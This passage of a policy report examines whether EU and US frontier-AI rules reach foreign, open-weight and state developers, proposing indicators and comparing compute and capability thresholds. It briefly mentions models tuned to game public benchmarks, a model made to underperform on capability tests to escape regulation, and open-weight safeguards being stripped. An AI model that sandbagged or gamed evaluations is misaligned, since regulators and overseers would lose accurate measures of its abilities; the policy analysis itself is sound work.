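Before placing a model on the EU market, a provider outside the EU must appoint an *authorised representative*, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations. This gives officials a local contact, but the representative may not hold any of the provider's assets from which they could collect a fine.

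Many open-weight developers don't need a representative. The European Commission exempts a provider from this duty, and from most documentation duties, if the model meets three conditions:

- its licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute it without monetisation
- its weights, architecture and usage information are public
- it isn't a systemic-risk model

The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the exemption does not apply and the provider has the same duties as a closed developer.

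N loses the exemption because its training run used twenty times the EU's compute threshold. DeepSeek may keep it for V4-Pro, since Epoch estimates that the model's training compute was 3% below the threshold. If that estimate is right and the licence qualifies, DeepSeek doesn't have to appoint anyone in the EU for that model. V3 and R1 came out before 2 August 2025, so DeepSeek has until 2 August 2027 to comply for those models.

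The exemption is reasonable because anyone can examine public weights, and a university group that releases a small model shouldn't have to pay for a representative in the EU. But it also lets a foreign developer release a strong model just below the threshold without a local contact, which is when a regulator may need one most. The Commission could designate such a model, which would end its exemption, but the Commission would then have to notify a company that had never needed an EU address.

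### Developers with no presence in an American state

New York's RAISE Act would cover N's model if a Buffalo firm ran it on its own server, even without N's knowledge, because the Act applies to models operated in the state. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained and does not mention where the training took place.

The US Constitution limits both claims. States can set conditions for what people sell within their borders, even if most of the burden falls elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. But a state court also needs jurisdiction over the defendant, which usually requires the defendant to have chosen some connection with the state.

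*J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011) closely resembles N's situation. A British company sold metal-cutting machines through an American distributor, and one of them injured a worker in New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no power over the manufacturer because it had not directed its business at that state. N, which uploaded a file for the whole world, could argue the same about New York. A foreign developer that sold subscriptions to thousands of Californians would find this much harder to argue in California. N's argument may also be weaker if the chips it rented were in a data centre in the state that sued.

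No foreign developer appears to have published a safety framework under either state law. Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates published frameworks in 2024 and 2025, but voluntarily, as signatories of the Seoul commitments. The lack of a published framework doesn't prove a breach, because the laws may not cover these developers. DeepSeek's known models all fall well below 10^26 FLOP on Epoch's estimates, and Alibaba, which easily meets the revenue test, hasn't said whether it has passed that compute threshold.

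### The EU code and the first information requests

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. In September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Of the eight frontier developers that Bommasani and colleagues named, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed the whole code. Three Chinese developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, had signed none of it, and neither had Meta, which is American. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and convince the Commission that it does in another way.

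Chinese model developers also did not sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by August. According to Zhang Ying's (2026) commentary for *Internet Law Review*, the computer maker Lenovo was the only Chinese signatory named in reports.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about twenty companies received questions about copyright (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Mondaq gives more than 30 for copyright alone, but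 the German news agency dpa, in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), reports more than 30 companies in total, which fits Virkkunen's account better.

Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received requests, without naming them. Neither the Commission nor any Chinese recipient appears to have published a reply. The requests therefore show that the Commission is willing to assert its authority over Chinese developers, but not that those developers accept it. According to Mondaq, the copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks, so some recipients had already ignored gentler approaches.

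If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. In May 2026 it still relied on companies to volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that after four or five meetings with Anthropic, the Commission had no access to Claude Mythos Preview. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) now lets it demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the weights and servers, and make the developer stop logging what the inspectors do. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. Before imposing a fine, it must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its findings.

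The Commission has also opened channels for staff to report their employer in confidence and for companies that build on a general-purpose model to report its provider, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The German software firm that used N's model could therefore tell the Commission that N had never supplied the required documentation.

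These powers are strongest against a hosted model, which its developer can switch off. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission says it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A recall can't remove copies of N's weights that people have already downloaded, and the access powers add little when officials can download the weights themselves. Officials would still need N's cooperation to get the training data and any stronger model that N hasn't released.

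### Italy's order and the bans on government devices

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. By then DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

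The order made the chatbot harder for ordinary users to get, but an Italian company could still download R1's weights and run the model itself, or use it through an American cloud, without sending any data to DeepSeek. The order was arguably a success for the Garante, which was concerned about data protection, but it would have achieved almost nothing for a safety regulator worried about what the model could do.

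DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which opened a case in June 2025 because the chatbot didn't warn users clearly enough that its answers might be false. The company offered binding commitments to improve the warnings, and the authority had closed the case by early January 2026. Within a year, a developer that had denied being subject to European law was negotiating with an Italian regulator. Clearer warnings are easy to add, though, and DeepSeek might have refused to hand over details of its training or to delay a release.

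Several governments have restricted only their own use of DeepSeek. Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January 2025, Australia banned it from federal government devices on 4 February, and New York State followed that month. These bans keep official data away from the company, which is their main purpose, and a government can enforce them on its own employees without DeepSeek's agreement. They place no duty on the developer and don't restrict what people do with the weights on their own devices.

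### State programmes

The AI Act can cover M, the invented state laboratory, even though it belongs to a government, because the Act's definition of a provider, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, includes public authorities and agencies. If M offered its model to European companies, it could have the same duties as a private developer. If it instead posted the weights for free, with no business purpose, it could argue that this wasn't a commercial activity.

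Most of M's work would probably fall outside the Act for other reasons:

- The Act doesn't affect the member states' own powers over national security.
- It excludes AI systems that people use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
- It doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market.

The military exclusion mentions AI *systems* but not general-purpose *models*, so its effect on a model is open to argument. This hardly matters for a secret model, which never reaches the market. For other models, it matters more that the exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. If a ministry used one system both to plan air defence and to answer letters about tax, the second use would bring the system within the Act.

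A U.S. state generally can't regulate a federal laboratory's operations. A foreign government's laboratory can claim immunity from American lawsuits under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, which makes an exception for commercial activity. The laboratory would risk losing that protection by selling access to Americans, but not by using its model in secret at home.

The rules can reach many publicly funded projects much more easily than M, because governments fund companies or civilian institutes that want users. The table compares three of these projects, using the developers' published figures, the formula for training compute from the previous section and the chip speed assumed for K.

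| Country | Project | Scale | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon 180B (2023), from the government-backed Technology Innovation Institute | 180 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| South Korea | A.X K1, SK Telecom's entry in the government's national model programme | 33 billion parameters in use per token, about 10 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^24 |
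| India | Sarvam, a start-up the government chose in April 2025 | 4,096 H100 chips for six months | At most 2.6 × 10^25 |

The first two models used less than half of the EU's compute threshold. India's allocation would have passed that threshold if Sarvam had spent all of it on one training run, which developers rarely do, but it was about a quarter of the threshold in California and New York. On these figures, none of the three projects would have made its developer a frontier developer under either state's law.

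The figures are between one and three years old, and governments are building much larger clusters. The Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 is building, was due to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026. At the efficiency assumed earlier, that would be enough for a 90-day training run of about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. But OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the site, so the Emirati government can't necessarily train its own model there. The table also lists only announced projects, so any secret ones are missing.

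### Is access to the market enough leverage?

People who think European rules can reach foreign developers can point to Google. The company had no obvious wish to stop favouring its own services in search results, but etailment reports that it changed how it displays results in Europe in September 2026, two months after the Commission fined it €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Chinese developers also have something to gain in Europe. Zhang writes that Siemens is integrating Alibaba's Qwen models into the software it sells to manufacturers. A buyer like Siemens will want legal certainty from its suppliers, so a developer that hopes to win such customers later has a reason to comply now.

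Suppose N earns €1 billion a year, including €40 million from European customers, and compliance costs €5 million a year. N would rather comply than lose those customers or face a fine of up to €30 million (3% of its turnover). If N only publishes weights and earns nothing in Europe, it would pay €5 million a year for very little benefit. It could formally leave the European market while Europeans kept downloading the model from other sites.

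Some European businesses also depend on Chinese models. Zhang reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3. If the Commission forced a popular Chinese model off the market, businesses like Floxy would face higher costs, while companies already running the weights themselves might keep using it. Each customer like Floxy makes access to Europe more valuable to DeepSeek and a ban more expensive for Europe. I think market access gives Europe real leverage over companies that sell a service, but very little over those that only release weights. It gives Europe none over a laboratory like M, which sells nothing.

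A developer's home government can do much more than the Commission, which can keep a model out of the EU but has no comparable power to shut one off in other countries. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models after an order from the US Department of Commerce, and users in Europe were among those affected (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)). Zhang writes that Washington later withdrew the order.

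China may soon have a similar power over open weights, which it could use before a model is released. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on models with at least two trillion parameters, at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute or a place in the top ten of a recognised ranking. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would meet the first test. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that publishing the weights of such a model would require an "automatic licence", but foreigners could use the model through an API without one. The draft would also ban the export of AI with powerful hacking abilities, unless the AI was already public.

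Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, expects China to use the licences mainly for monitoring, because open releases are central to its AI strategy, but notes that the ministries could also use them to delay or block a release. Zhang had already warned in August that Chinese developers were under pressure from both sides, since expanding in Europe might provoke restrictions at home. If the draft becomes law, a European regulator worried about a particular Chinese model might achieve more by asking Beijing to withhold the licence than by fining the developer afterwards. But Beijing would decide for its own reasons, and might well want the model used abroad.

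## Which indicators would show that the regulated set is unrepresentative

Regulators in Europe and America can measure how close the developers outside their rules have come to the frontier, whatever Beijing decides about export licences. Which of these developers are closest changes quickly. By September 2026 Xiaomi, Z.ai and Moonshot, none of which were on Bommasani and colleagues' 2025 list, had higher-scoring models than Alibaba or DeepSeek. Regulators that decide in advance which results would show that the regulated set is unrepresentative will find it harder to explain those results away later.

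### Assumption-based planning

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method that RAND, an American research institute, developed while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. Planners had usually extrapolated trends into one most likely future, which worked badly once the Cold War ended and no single future was very likely. The RAND method starts instead from a plan that already exists and has five steps:

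1. List the assumptions behind the plan. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it.
2. Work out how each important assumption could fail within the period the plan covers. The failure only has to be plausible.
3. Choose *signposts*, events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define *shaping actions*, which usually try to keep the assumption true.
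5. Define *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* explains the last two steps with the example of someone who needs an unreliable car for a dinner date. Repairing the car is a shaping action, while asking beforehand to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

The oil company Shell used signposts when it considered building a gas platform in the North Atlantic. The project depended on high gas prices, which could fall if Europe dropped its informal 35% limit on the Soviet share of its gas market. Shell's planners thought this would require political change in Moscow, so they identified people who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. When Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser in 1985, Shell had a warning that gas prices might fall.

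Dewar and colleagues want a signpost to be both unambiguous and genuine. One United Nations peacekeeping mission, for example, would not have shown that the UN was replacing the United States as the world's policeman, so planners have to decide beforehand how many missions would be enough. Similarly, one Chinese model at the top of one benchmark is weak evidence that the regulated set is out of date. Signals can also be deliberately misleading, as when an army sends false messages or a developer tunes a model to a public test.

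The method also helps to decide whether to act now or wait for a signpost. Waiting is safe if the signpost will appear early enough for the response to take effect before the assumption fails, or if the response is quick enough to work afterwards. Suppose the best developer outside the rules is eight months behind the leader and gains one month every quarter. The gap will fall to three months in 15 months, and the regulator wants its rules to cover the developer before then. If measurements arrive a month late and designation takes 14 months from investigation to compliance, as in the iPadOS case, the regulator has to start today, because waiting until the gap falls to six months would leave too little time.

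### The four claims as assumptions

Each of the four claims in the opening section can fail in its own way, so each needs its own signposts.

| Claim | How it could fail | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| The developers are few | Computing power spreads, or matching a leader becomes cheap | Concentration of compute; cost of reproducing a capability |
| Regulators can tell who they are | A strong model comes from a developer that no regulator had heard of | Large training customers that cloud companies report but no register contains |
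| The law can reach them | Foreign developers ignore the rules or give up the market | Coverage ratio; share of use outside the set; replies to information requests |
| The set changes slowly enough | Followers catch up before the law can cover them | Lag in months; dangerous-capability results |

Six of these measurements can become regular indicators. In the formulas below, "outside" means outside the regulated set, and the delays are rough estimates.

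| Indicator | Formula | Source | Delay | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage ratio | Regulated developers within *d* points of the best score ÷ all developers within *d* points | Independent test indexes | Days after a release | A new version of the index |
| Lag | Release date of the best outside model − last date when the best regulated model scored no higher | Test indexes with release dates | Days to months | A model tuned to the tests |
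| Share of use | Tokens or downloads going to outside models ÷ all tokens or downloads | Cloud companies, model marketplaces, Hugging Face | About a month | Automated downloads |
| Concentration of compute | Sum of the squares of developers' percentage shares | Estimates of chip ownership and use | Several months | A change in who is counted |
| Cost of a fixed capability | FLOP needed to match a chosen model × price per FLOP | Compute estimates and rental prices | Months | An unusually inefficient starting model |
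| Dangerous capability | Number of outside models that reach a set level on a dangerous task | Government testers | Weeks to months | Success on short tasks that doesn't carry over to real attacks |

None of the six indicators would reveal a developer that publishes nothing. L, the start-up with no product, and M, the state laboratory, would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator of the coverage ratio. To test the second claim, that developers are identifiable, a regulator therefore has to compare lists, for instance by checking cloud companies' large customers against New York's register.

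### The coverage ratio in September 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers, combines the results into an Intelligence Index. The table gives each developer's best score in late September 2026, when the index was at version 4.3. Xiaomi's score comes from its own announcement. The last column assumes that frontier rules bind only American developers in practice, because nobody has yet shown that the rules can make a Chinese developer comply.

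| Developer | Best score | Points behind | Bound in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 58 | 0 | yes |
| OpenAI | 53 | 5 | yes |
| Xiaomi | 46.3 | 11.7 | no |
| SpaceXAI | 46 | 12 | yes |
| Z.ai | 45 | 13 | no |
| Moonshot | 44 | 14 | no |

Of these six, only Anthropic and OpenAI are within ten points of the best score, and the rules cover both, so coverage is 100%. All six are within 15 points, but the rules cover three of them, so coverage falls to 50%. The rules can therefore appear to cover the whole frontier or only half of it, depending on the cutoff.

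The table leaves out two large American developers, Meta and Google. Meta scored 48 on the same version, ten points behind Anthropic. Google returned to the top three when it released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to Artificial Analysis, so it must have scored at least about as high as Meta and also be within ten points. Adding both raises coverage at the longer distance, but the result still depends on which distance is used.

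| Distance from the best score | Developers counted | Bound in practice | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 12 points | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 13 points | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 15 points | 8 | 5 | 63% |

Alibaba, which scores 40, would enter at 18 points, and DeepSeek, which scores 36, would enter at 22 points. If no other developer entered with them, coverage would fall to five out of ten.

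Meta's position at the ten-point line shows that a single cut-off is sensitive to small changes in scoring. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it graded some answers in August, and the score of Meta's then-current model rose by 2.7 points, while most models moved by less than one. A change of that size in either direction could decide whether Meta counts. Removing Meta would leave coverage at 100% but reduce the number of developers from four to three.

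The result also depends on what "bound" means. If it means having signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, Meta is excluded because it signed none of the code, and coverage is three out of four within ten points and four out of eight within 15. If it means having signed the White House Accord, the result is the same as for American developers, since all five signed. A regulator should publish the ratio for companies the law covers alongside the ratio for companies that comply, because a wide gap points to a problem of reach rather than definition.

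The number of developers counted is also useful, because a ratio of 80% could mean four out of five or 40 out of 50.

### Choosing the distance

A gap in points is easier to interpret when converted into time. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scores 50 on version 4.3, and Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, scores 58. The best score rose by eight points in about three and a half months, about 2.3 points a month. At that rate, a ten-point gap represents a little over four months of progress, and a 15-point gap represents about six and a half.

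If defenders need three months to prepare for a new ability, the regulator should look at developers up to about seven points behind the leader, all of whom are American in the September figures. If defenders need six months, it should look up to about 14 points behind, a range that includes eight developers, three of them Chinese. The wider range seems better for most rules, because investigating and designating a company takes longer than six months even when all goes well.

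The conversion is rough because most of the eight points came from one release. On 7 September the best score was still 53, so Z.ai and Moonshot were within ten points of it. Two weeks later Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and both companies fell outside that range, although their models hadn't changed. Coverage within ten points rose because the leader had moved ahead, and this change is real but may be brief. Reporting coverage at several distances, as in the table above, makes such jumps easier to recognise.

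### When the tests change

Artificial Analysis revises its index often, to keep pace with better models and prevent gaming. For example, GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, made up 20% of the index in June, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and 10% in September. The November version does not include it.

A new version of the tests can separate two models that previously had the same score. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on version 4.3. In a comparison Google DeepMind published, Astra scores 57 on version 5.0 and Fable 5.1 scores 49. If one model had come from a regulated developer and the other from an unregulated one, the regulator might have concluded that one had pulled eight points ahead, when only the tests had changed.

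A regulator can still use scores from different versions by following the same pair of models through both. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3 third overall at 57, two points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By late September K3 was 14 points behind the leader, which could have been an effect of the new tests. But on version 4.3 GPT-5.6 Sol scores 47 and K3 scores 44, so the gap between them had grown by only one point. The other 11 points separate GPT-5.6 Sol from Opus 5.5, a newer model. On this evidence, the American leaders did increase their lead over the summer.

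A longer comparison is less certain because the tests became harder. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) lists scores for 30 April of 60 for OpenAI, 57 each for Google and Anthropic, 54 each for Moonshot and Xiaomi, and 52 for DeepSeek. All six developers were within ten points of the lead, and three of them were covered. Five months later, four developers were within ten points, and all four were covered. Some of that change reflects new American models and some reflects the harder tests. Only running April's models on September's version would show how much each contributed.

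Gaming is a smaller problem than it was, because tests with private questions or answers made up 45% of the weight in version 4.3, up from 40% in the previous version. But developers can still practise for the tests that make up the rest. Most developers want high scores for their marketing, so gaming is more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide a capable developer. That incentive would reverse if a high score brought a company under the law. An open-weight developer couldn't hide a released model's ability for long, since anyone can test the weights, but a company that sells access through an API could restrict who tests its model.

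The index also measures general ability. Artificial Analysis describes the November version as mainly text-based and in English, with equal weight on knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. A specialised biological model like AlphaFold would not appear in it, nor would a model that a company uses only internally.

### The lag outside the set

The regulator needs to know how far developers outside the set trail those inside it. The published lags between open-weight and closed models don't quite measure that gap, because they compare different groups. Some American companies publish weights, and some Chinese companies don't.

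Xiaomi scored 46.3 in late September. A regulated developer had passed that score by 10 June, when Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first, so Xiaomi lagged by at least about three and a half months. The lag could be longer, since an earlier American model may also have passed 46.3. This rough estimate is consistent with Epoch's average lag of four months for open-weight models.

A single release can sharply change a developer's lag. Xiaomi's previous flagship, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored only 26 on version 4.3, and its replacement gained about 20 points. A regulator that had measured Xiaomi's lag at the start of September would have concluded that the company was far behind. Measuring the best outside developer at any given time is safer than following a fixed list of rivals.

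### Compute concentration and the cost of catching up

The Herfindahl index for compute, which is the sum of developers' squared shares, depends heavily on which developers are counted. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 28% of the chips used by the five leading American developers, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16% and SpaceXAI 10%. The index for these five is about 2,200, about the same as for four or five developers with equal shares.

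If the total is all the world's AI compute, OpenAI's share falls to about 12.5% and the others shrink in proportion. The five contribute only about 430 to the index. The remaining compute would add very little if thousands of small users shared it, but far more if a few companies or governments held most of it. A regulator has to choose which total to use before the first measurement and keep using it, because switching later would look like a change in the market.

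A fall in the concentration index would suggest that more organisations can afford large training runs, but the index doesn't measure whether the law covers them. The index could also rise sharply while the regulated set became less representative, for example if a foreign state laboratory bought half the world's chips.

A regulator can track the cost of matching a fixed capability to see when followers no longer need so many chips. It first chooses a model with a worrying capability, then estimates each year how much an equally capable model would cost to train. At the rental prices assumed earlier, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $700 million. If the compute required falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch's best guess, the cost drops below $10 million after about 22 months. If it falls only threefold a year, this takes almost four years. The regulator can reduce the uncertainty by checking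 the forecast against the models that followers release.

The price of running a model is much easier to observe. GLM-5.3-Flash, from Z.ai, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra both score 42 on version 4.3, but Artificial Analysis paid an average of $0.25 per task for the first and $1.40 for the second. A low price gives customers a reason to switch to a developer the rules don't cover, so it can be an early sign of a change in the share of use. It doesn't prove that the model was cheap to train, because a developer may sell at a loss to win customers.

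### Use and dangerous capabilities

No single source records all use of AI models. Model marketplaces record how much text their customers process with each model, and Hugging Face counts downloads, but both figures can mislead. For example, a company whose test server downloads the same model every night adds about 30 downloads a month, while a company that downloads it once and serves a million people adds one. Cloud companies could supply better figures if a regulator required them to report the total use of each developer's models, without naming customers.

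One user is enough to cause a rare catastrophe, so a regulator worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons should give more weight to tests of dangerous capabilities than to the share of use, even though the tests are slower and cover fewer models.

Such tests should use the same tasks and effort for models inside and outside the set. Otherwise a weak result may only mean that the tester spent less time on a foreign model. Refusal rates are not a substitute for these tests. Artificial Analysis's Safety Index, introduced on 1 December 2026, measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, but an open-weight model could do well on it and still help an attacker who had removed the safeguards.

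### Illustrative triggers

The levels below are examples, and a regulator would have to set its own before seeing the next round of data. Most count only if the reading is repeated, because Dewar and colleagues advise weighing several instances for and against before treating a signpost as clear.

| Indicator | Illustrative trigger | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage ratio at a six-month distance | Below 75% in two consecutive quarters, on one version of the index | Moves as models appear |
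| Lag of the best outside developer | Below three months for two successive leading models | Moves as models appear |
| Share of use outside the set | Above 25% for six months | Lags |
| Concentration of compute among leading developers | Herfindahl index below 1,500 | Leads |
| Cost of a capability the regulator considers dangerous | Below $10 million | Leads |
| Dangerous-capability results | One outside model at the level where regulated developers must add safeguards, confirmed by a second tester | Lags release, but closest to harm |

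In September, coverage at a six-month distance was 63%, so a second such quarter would set off the first trigger. The lag trigger would not have gone off, since Xiaomi was at least three and a half months behind, and the end-2025 compute estimate of 2,200 was well above 1,500. These readings suggest that the main weakness in September was the law's reach over Chinese developers. There were eight developers near the frontier, which was still a manageable number.

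Compute and cost indicators can give early warning because a developer has to obtain chips, or learn to do without them, before it can release a model. Reporting delays can cancel that early warning. Suppose a newcomer installs its chips in January and releases a strong model in July. If an estimate of its chips appears in June, the regulator gains only one month over waiting for test scores, which can come out within a day of a release, as they did for Kimi K3. Quarterly reports from cloud companies would show the chips by April, three months before the release.

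One model is enough to set off the dangerous-capability trigger because waiting for a second could use up the time defenders have. Changes in the coverage ratio warrant a longer wait before acting, since a single release can move the ratio by a third or more and the next release by a regulated developer may move it back.

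## How the scope of the rules could adapt

When an indicator crosses its trigger level, somebody needs the power to change the rules. In the EU, the Commission can change the definition of a systemic-risk model without new legislation. California and New York wrote their definitions into statutes, so their legislatures would have to change them.

### The Commission's power and the studies of October 2025

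According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission amends the 10^25 FLOP threshold by *delegated act*, a measure the law lets it adopt itself. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission can amend the Annex XIII criteria for designation in the same way.

If the Commission spends six months on drafting and consultation, and nobody asks for more time, the new threshold would take effect about nine months after the Commission decided to change it. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they would more than triple in that time.

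In October 2025 the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published six studies by outside experts to help with such decisions. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and focusing on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They expect the current threshold to cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also want a permanent expert body to monitor the threshold continuously and formally review it twice a year.

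By Epoch's estimate, their figure would have missed GPT-5, which is a large gap. Erben and colleagues accept some gaps because the Commission can designate models below the threshold, but it would have to do this more often with a higher threshold.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting users as well. Companies with more than several thousand users would report monthly user figures for each model they offer, including models made by other developers. The regulator would add up the figures for each model and treat reach as a risk factor once a model had millions of users. The proposal is mainly about biased models that gradually shape public opinion, and Röttger and colleagues don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. The criterion would therefore do little to find dangerous frontier models,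 but the monthly reports would provide good figures for the share of use that goes to models outside the regulated set.

The Commission has made little progress towards changing the threshold since then. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) relays a report on an internal Commission note from February, which made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave low priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu still listed the threshold as 10^25 on 3 September 2026, after the summer's amendments. The Commission's order of priorities is awkward, because raising the threshold would make the systemic-risk criteria more important for designation.

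### California's yearly recommendations

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology now makes yearly recommendations to the legislature instead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists the removal of the Attorney General's power among the changes that answered opponents' concerns, along with raising the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

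The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official register entry, showed no report in early August 2026. California's laws normally take effect on the 1 January after they pass, so a change the department recommends in its first report would probably apply from January 2028 at the earliest.

The vetoed SB 1047 would have been quicker to update. In one amended version, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, a new state division would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. Another version, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, included a safeguard that kept the bill's own definition in force until the agency replaced it.

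*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, includes the question of which companies to cover among the choices that will shape California's management of AI risk for years. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out what the department must consider when it answers:

- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards
- comments from companies, academics, the open-source community and government bodies
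- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them
- how simple the test is
- whether outsiders can verify the result

The third and fourth factors favour an absolute compute threshold, because a developer can check it against its own plans. A developer can't know a model's test scores before training it, and under a relative threshold, whether the rules cover a developer depends on other companies' training runs. Capability tests do better on the last factor, at least for released models, because outsiders can run the tests.

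### One threshold can't serve two purposes

Erben and colleagues ask whether a threshold should be used to identify the models at the frontier, so that regulators learn what is coming, or to cover every model with a particular level of ability. They prefer the first use. The two uses require changing the threshold in opposite directions.

Suppose 10^26 FLOP is the right threshold for both purposes today. The largest training runs grow fivefold a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a fixed ability falls sixfold a year.

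| Years from now | Threshold that follows the frontier (FLOP) | Threshold that follows a fixed ability (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

After two years, the right thresholds differ by a factor of 900. Lowering the threshold to keep covering models with a given ability would also cover many older models that used a lot of compute inefficiently. Erben and colleagues therefore treat lowering it as a last resort.

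The table below compares how the main designs trade omission against dilution.

| Design | Error it reduces | Error it adds | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher absolute threshold | Dilution | Omission of efficient models | Stop a run just below the threshold |
| Lower absolute threshold | Omission | Dilution by older models | Distil a stronger model |
| Relative threshold | Dilution as training runs grow | Omission of older dangerous models | Delay a release until a leader's next run raises the threshold |
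| Capability test | Omission of cheap, strong models | Dilution, if the required score never rises | Make the model underperform |
| Several criteria, all required | Dilution | Omission | Fail any one of them |
| Several criteria, any one sufficient | Omission | Dilution | Stay below all of them |
| Tiers of duty | Dilution of the heaviest supervision | Omission from the top tier | Stay in a lower tier |
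| Reserve power to designate | Omission | Some dilution, if officials use it too freely | Keep the model secret |

A reserve power works only if officials use it. Caputo expects the AI Act's compute threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only clear cut-off officials have.

### How a relative threshold can release a dangerous model

Suppose a law covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Developer A, a hypothetical company, has the largest run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Developer C's model used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and government testers find that it can help a novice make a biological weapon.

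A year later, A trains a model with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which raises the threshold to 2.5 × 10^26. C no longer has any duties for its model, although the model's capabilities haven't changed. If defenders need two years to develop a treatment, C's duties end halfway through.

Supporters of relative thresholds can reply that old models become less dangerous. Erben and colleagues point out that society may build up its resilience or use newer AI models to defend itself. That is a good reason to release C from the rules once the defences are strong enough, but A's new training run is no evidence that they are. A law could use the relative threshold only to decide which new models to cover, and keep C's model covered until the regulator finds that the defences are ready.

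A relative threshold also depends on a figure that leading developers have stopped publishing. If A kept its new run secret, the threshold would stay at 5 × 10^25 and A's smaller rivals would remain under the rules. If A announced the run, it could free its own older models from the rules. Erben and colleagues warn about this kind of strategic disclosure. As one remedy, they suggest basing the threshold on the overall growth of frontier training runs, which no single company controls.

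### Capability tests and combined criteria

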